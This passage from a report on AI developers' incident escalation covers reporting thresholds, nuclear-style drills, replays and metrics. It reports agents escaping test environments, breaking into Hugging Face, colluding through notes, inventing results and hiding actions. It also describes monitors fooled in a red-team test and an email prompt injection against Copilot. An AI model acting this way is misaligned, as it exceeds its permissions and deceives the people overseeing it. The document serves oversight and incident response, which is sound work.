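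Some of those people would be writing a thriller. Others would be ill or frightened by their own thoughts, and a visit from armed officers could harm them. People who expect to be reported may also stop describing such thoughts to anyone. OpenAI has cited respect for the shooter's privacy as a reason for its decision.

British Columbia replies that OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and approximate location, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI could therefore have made the report, but a low reporting threshold for everyone might still be unwise.

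But the argument from numbers is weaker for this account than for the 8,000, because a case that a dozen employees debate should be much more likely to be real than a random alert. Privacy is also a poor reason to keep this case from leaders, because staff had already read the conversations. Here too, the threshold for telling leaders can be much lower than the threshold for telling outsiders.

#### What changed, and what a written reason could add

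OpenAI has since lowered, in practice, its threshold for referring accounts to the police. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* quotes a letter to the Canadian government in which the company said it would refer the same account if it found it today. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the company has committed to notifying authorities about credible threats. Altman apologised in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", and the province wants a court to order further changes.

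A new threshold will still produce close cases. Whoever decides not to act on one should write down the reason, the fact that would change the decision, and a date to review it. For an account like this one, staff might have written that they saw no date or target but would call the police if the user returned under another name. Someone would then have had to search for a second account.

Lawyers may dislike such notes because a court can demand them. That risk is real, and it will tempt people to write only "does not meet threshold". But at OpenAI the dispute became public anyway, through people who disagreed with the outcome. A company with sound reasons would be better off having a record of them. Neither hospitals nor AI developers have published figures on whether written reasons lead to better decisions, so the remedy is untested.

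Staff who disagree with a leader's decision also need someone to appeal to. Martha's Rule lets a worried nurse ask a second team for a review, and an AI developer could similarly let employees ask one member of the board's safety committee for a review within 24 hours. This could be useful even if the reviewer rarely overruled the chief executive, because leaders who expect a review are likely to explain their decisions more carefully.

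Leaders can also treat an incident that did little damage as a warning and act on it. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR paid access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems without success. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either case (METR, 2026). It treated both events as near misses and spent more on security.

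## Testing the scheme and revising it

Serious incidents are too rare to be the only test of an escalation scheme, and by the time one exposes a fault in the scheme, that fault may already have caused harm. US nuclear plants have the same problem, so their regulator scores crews mostly on drills.

### How the NRC scores drills

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's drill indicator covers three tasks: choosing the right emergency class, notifying the authorities, and recommending how to protect the public, such as by evacuating. A plant's score is the percentage of these tasks that its crews did accurately and on time. Under the commission's guidance, plants must count real emergencies as well as formal exercises, and they can't exclude a result for poor performance.

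The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2020) sets the pass mark at 90 percent over two years. Below that, a plant gets extra oversight, and below 70 percent the NRC takes part in the corrections. The pass mark is based on exercises between 1994 and 1997, in which crews failed at 51 of about 1,410 tasks, a success rate of 96 percent. That rate is partly an assumption, because the NRC counted a task as a success whenever the inspectors' report mentioned no problem with it.

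The NRC expected a typical plant to have about 60 scored tasks a year, or 120 over two years. If failures are independent, a plant with a true success rate of 96 percent will almost never score below the 90 percent threshold, but one with a true rate of 88 percent will still pass about three times in ten.

A single score can also hide a serious weakness. Only about five of the 60 tasks each year are recommendations for protecting the public. A plant could get all five wrong and everything else right and still score 92 percent, though inspectors would presumably notice. An AI developer should separately score its rare, important decisions, such as whether to warn an outside company.

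The NRC foresaw that a plant could use the same team every year and coach it through "dress rehearsals" before the scored drill. It therefore added a second indicator, under which it expects at least 80 percent of key emergency staff to take part in drills.

Plants can also raise a poor score by holding more drills. A plant that fails 14 of 120 tasks scores 88 percent. If it adds 30 easy tasks and its crews get them all right, its score rises to 91 percent. The NRC decided this was an advantage, since extra practice makes crews better. That reasoning is fair if the extra drills are as hard as the old ones.

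NEI's industry draft, *Proposed Performance Objectives and Associated Metrics for a Performance-Based EP Program* (2023), would use a count of failures instead of a percentage, and two failures in two years would be too many. A plant couldn't offset failures by adding successful drills, but it would have a reason to hold as few drills as the rules allow and to keep them easy.

Even a high score earned honestly mainly shows that crews can apply their triggers to scenarios written with those triggers in mind. It is weak evidence of how a crew would handle an event the triggers don't cover, or how it would act when it doesn't know it is being watched.

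### What AI developers and governments have published

No AI developer appears to have published comparable scores. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that Anthropic's policy on scaling up its models includes incident readiness exercises. OpenAI told Axios in October 2026 that its teams work through possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises", according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026). Neither account of these exercises gives results, so outsiders can't tell whether they included phoning a chief executive at night.

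Governments have published a little more. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* describes the first US federal exercise on an AI security incident, held in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours talking through a simulated attack. The US Army held exercises with technology companies in September 2025 and April 2026. In the second, 14 senior executives from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft spent half a day on an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The Army wanted to learn how AI could defend its networks, so it didn't test how an AI developer handles its own model's misbehaviour.

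Outsiders have tested developers' monitors more directly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. In October METR reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI, which found several new weaknesses. These tests are valuable, but they check whether an alert appears, not what responders do with it, and OpenAI's responders had an alert on 27 June.

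### Replaying a past incident

A developer can find out what its staff would do with an alert by replaying an old incident to people who didn't work on it. Someone who knows the case prepares a packet for each hour or day, containing only what staff had seen by then. The participants write down what they would do and whom they would call before opening the next packet. If they ask a question, the organiser answers only with information they could have got from a log or a colleague at that time.

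The July break-in at Hugging Face would be a good incident to replay, with packets for late May, 27 June and 5 July. A fourth packet could cover 6 July. OpenAI's technical report records three failed attempts that day to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, less than twelve hours after it came back online. The report doesn't say whether anyone noticed the attempts before the tests resumed on 7 July. The organiser should therefore leave the attempts out of the packet and see whether any responder asks for the log.

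Participants in a replay know that something went wrong, so they will be unusually suspicious. The organiser can reduce this suspicion by mixing in packets from harmless alerts of the same period, and measure it by counting how many of those the responders escalate. Most people in the industry know the Hugging Face story, so a developer would get more honest answers by using its own obscure incidents with the names changed.

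OpenAI's replay tested only its monitoring software, which the company had already improved with hindsight. A fairer method is to write new triggers from half of the company's past incidents and test them on the other half.

### Giving several responders the same cases

A trigger is unreliable if the outcome depends on who is on shift. To check this, a developer can give the same written cases to several responders, who answer separately and within a few minutes, much as Haustein and colleagues did with national health officials. The people who wrote the triggers shouldn't take part, because they already know what the wording was intended to mean.

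*Illustration only: five responders judge six cases. Five people make ten pairs, so the last column is out of ten.*

| Case | Should they escalate? | Would escalate | Would not | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 gigabytes leave a server holding weights, and a backup is a plausible explanation | Yes | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| An agent logs in with a password that is not on its list | Yes | 5 | 0 | 10 |
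| A filter's log is blank for nine minutes, and the limit is ten | No | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| An agent scans the network during a hacking test, and no record shows that the test permits it | Yes | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Agents in separate tests leave notes for one another | Yes | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| The company's own staff attack a test server, as scheduled | No | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Of the 60 pairs, 44 agree, or 73 percent. That sounds respectable, but some agreement is luck. The responders chose to escalate in 16 of their 30 answers, so two answers picked at random would match about 50 percent of the time. A common correction, called kappa, divides the agreement beyond luck by the most there could be:

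(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.46

The responders are a little under halfway from guessing to perfect agreement.

The separate rows are more useful than the total. The responder who escalated the nine-minute gap did no harm, because anyone may call early. The network scan and the agents' notes need work. The scan needs the stricter judgement trigger, which requires a record that the test permits the activity.

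Responders can agree with each other and still be wrong. If all five had ignored the agents' notes, agreement would have risen to 83 percent and the company would have missed more. So someone has to settle the correct answers beforehand, preferably a small group that includes a person from outside the response team.

Five responders are enough to find a badly worded trigger but too few to measure anything precisely. If 80% of staff would escalate a case, three or fewer in a sample of five would do so about a quarter of the time. After rewriting a trigger, the company should test it on new cases, because responders will have talked about the old ones.

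### Unannounced drills

People behave differently when a phone call wakes them than when they fill in a questionnaire at a desk, so a developer also needs some unannounced drills. These can be short; the NRC's *Attachment 82001.01* suggests that a performance drill should take no more than two hours of participants' time.

Suppose the on-call responder gets an email at 02:30 on a Sunday from someone claiming to be an outside researcher, who says two of the company's agents are bidding against each other on a public auction site. Both agents have permission to use the internet and neither has used an unlisted password, so no escalation trigger applies. The head of research has agreed in advance not to answer the phone.

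In the exercise, the responder does well to phone a lead within 15 minutes, even without a trigger to cite. The lead then has to contact the deputy when the head of research hasn't responded after 20 minutes. Finally, the deputy should log in and stop a real run. A small test run is good for this because stopping it wastes a few hundred dollars at most, and the attempt may reveal a problem such as an expired password.

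One person has to control the drill. The controller joins the call early, stops anyone who is about to contact a regulator or another company, and ends the drill at once if a real incident begins. Staff should treat every alert as real until the controller tells them otherwise. Otherwise, if the company drills often, they may come to assume that a strange alert at night is another exercise.

A handful of successful drills is weak evidence that staff will handle incidents reliably. Staff who would mishandle one incident in five would still pass four drills in a row about 41 percent of the time. More frequent drills would disrupt people's sleep, so software should test whatever it can. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work, though these don't test how staff respond.

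### Four measures, and how people could game them

Between drills, developers can use four figures from real work to track whether the scheme is getting better or worse. The most important is the time from the first signal to when the first leader is told, which depends heavily on what counts as a signal.

The OpenAI leaders in charge of incidents learned of the agents' break-in on 5 July. That was 54 days after the first message between agents, about 40 days after an internal team noticed such messages, eight days after the network-scanning alert, and less than a day after the alert that opened the security incident. A company could make its response look fast by counting from the last of these events. It should count from the earliest sign later found in the records, even if nobody saw it at the time. It can also report the time since a person first noticed a sign.

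*Measures worth keeping. The checks are suggestions.*

| Measure | How people could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first signal to first leader told | Start the clock late, or send the leader a vague message early | Someone outside the response team dates the first signal and reads the first report |
| Share of escalations that proved unnecessary | Stop making doubtful calls, or relabel false alarms as "precautions" | Re-examine a random sample of alerts that nobody escalated |
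| Incidents that outsiders found first | Log many trivial internal finds so that the share falls | Report the number at each severity level, and the finder's name if they agree |
| Decisions delayed because a needed item was not on the list | Blame the delay on "complexity", or put everything on the list | Compare the leader's questions during the incident with the list |

A low share of unnecessary escalations may indicate a problem. If a head of research has agreed to accept twenty needless calls for each real incident, but only one call in five turns out to be needless, staff are probably waiting until they are nearly certain before they call. A target for the share of unnecessary escalations should have a lower limit as well as an upper one.

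The count of incidents that outsiders found first is harder to fake, because the outsiders can report what they found. Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* reports that Transluce, a research lab, found failed attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website in May and June 2026. Transluce told the government on 28 September, and said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. The developer should count such a case as "possibly ours" until it has checked. Otherwise, it could keep the count down by leaving cases uncertain.

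Comparisons between teams also need care. NEI (2018) pointed out that nuclear sites used different notification forms, so one site had to get an entry right that another site's form didn't include. Two teams at an AI developer with different report templates would have the same problem. Tying anyone's bonus to these figures would also be a mistake, because the people who produce them are best placed to make them look better without any real improvement.

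### Who may change a trigger

Tightening a trigger is usually safer than loosening it, so a duty lead should be able to tighten one immediately, for up to 30 days. Loosening or deleting a trigger should require a written reason and the approval of a leader whose own project doesn't benefit, so the head of a delayed training run should not be the one to approve loosening its triggers.

A tighter trigger may also cause more false alarms, so the 30-day limit ensures that someone checks how many there were before making the change permanent.

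Before permanently changing a trigger, staff should test the new wording on past incidents and on last month's logs. Testing on past incidents shows whether the trigger would miss something it used to catch, and testing on the logs shows how often it would wake somebody. Each change also needs a date, an owner and a plan for telling people, as CDC's reviewers advised.

#### During a long incident

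Some incidents continue after the triggers and questions that staff began with have stopped being useful. OpenAI shut down its hacking tests in July, but in late September its review of the agents' past activity was still finding contacts with US government websites. By then, the question "Is the system still acting?" had mostly given way to "Who else did it touch, and have we told them?"

Someone outside the response team should review the list daily in the first week and weekly after that. The reviewer can remove questions whose answers no longer affect a decision, and should ask which new discovery would reopen the incident at a higher level. Staff who have spent two months on a case may treat another affected website as routine, even though its owner is hearing about the problem for the first time.

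#### After a near miss

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that aviation, health care and heavy industry collect reports on near misses as well as accidents, and use them to review single cases and find patterns across many. The paper's AI examples include an attack on Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent, in which testers hid instructions in an email and extracted a user's sensitive information without the user knowing. Because testers carried out the attack, Microsoft could learn from the weakness without a criminal having exploited it.

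After a near miss, a developer should find out which protection stopped the harm and whether it would work again. If only luck prevented the harm, the case deserves the same review as an incident that did damage. One example is the theft of METR's key in March, which METR (2026) traces to a researcher who was running agents on a server behind a login page. A flaw in the software, which an AI had largely written, silently switched off the login check.

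Beyond the need to fix this researcher's program, a more general lesson for METR is that a login check can fail without anyone noticing. Software should therefore regularly try to open each protected page without a password and alert someone if it succeeds. In a drill a few months later, the controller could test the new alert by deliberately switching off one check on a harmless page.

### METR's call for tracking and independent investigation

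A single company has few near misses to learn from, and its own reviewers may be lenient. In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, METR published a proposal for independent researchers to investigate incidents of this kind. Under the proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, AI companies would track incidents systematically, and outsiders would lead the investigations of the most serious ones, or at least review them in depth.

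METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, inventing results or hiding what they had done. The cases came from public reports, private reports by companies, and cheating on METR's own tests. METR rated each incident by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people.

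The number counts the cases METR learned about, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. Nor can readers use it to tell which company has the worst record, because a more candid company would contribute more cases. But developers can already use the collection as material for replays and agreement tests.

METR proposes that investigators first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether it deceived anyone or worked with other agents. They would then look for the cause, including whether a particular training run had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would work. To do this, they would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also remove parts of that data and see whether the behaviour changed.

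METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. It has an interest in such investigations, since it has raised money partly to investigate AI incidents. Its proposal concentrates on the model, but investigators should also use the staff interviews to ask about escalation, because retraining the model won't fix problems with how staff escalate incidents.

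The short investigation at OpenAI suggests why access matters. In *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express), METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the AI analysis that investigators relied on "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

Since then, developers have agreed to more outside scrutiny. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that both companies have agreed to let evaluators work inside them, and that the leaders of several developers signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent auditors. These commitments are all voluntary. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other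 significant business with the company they assess.
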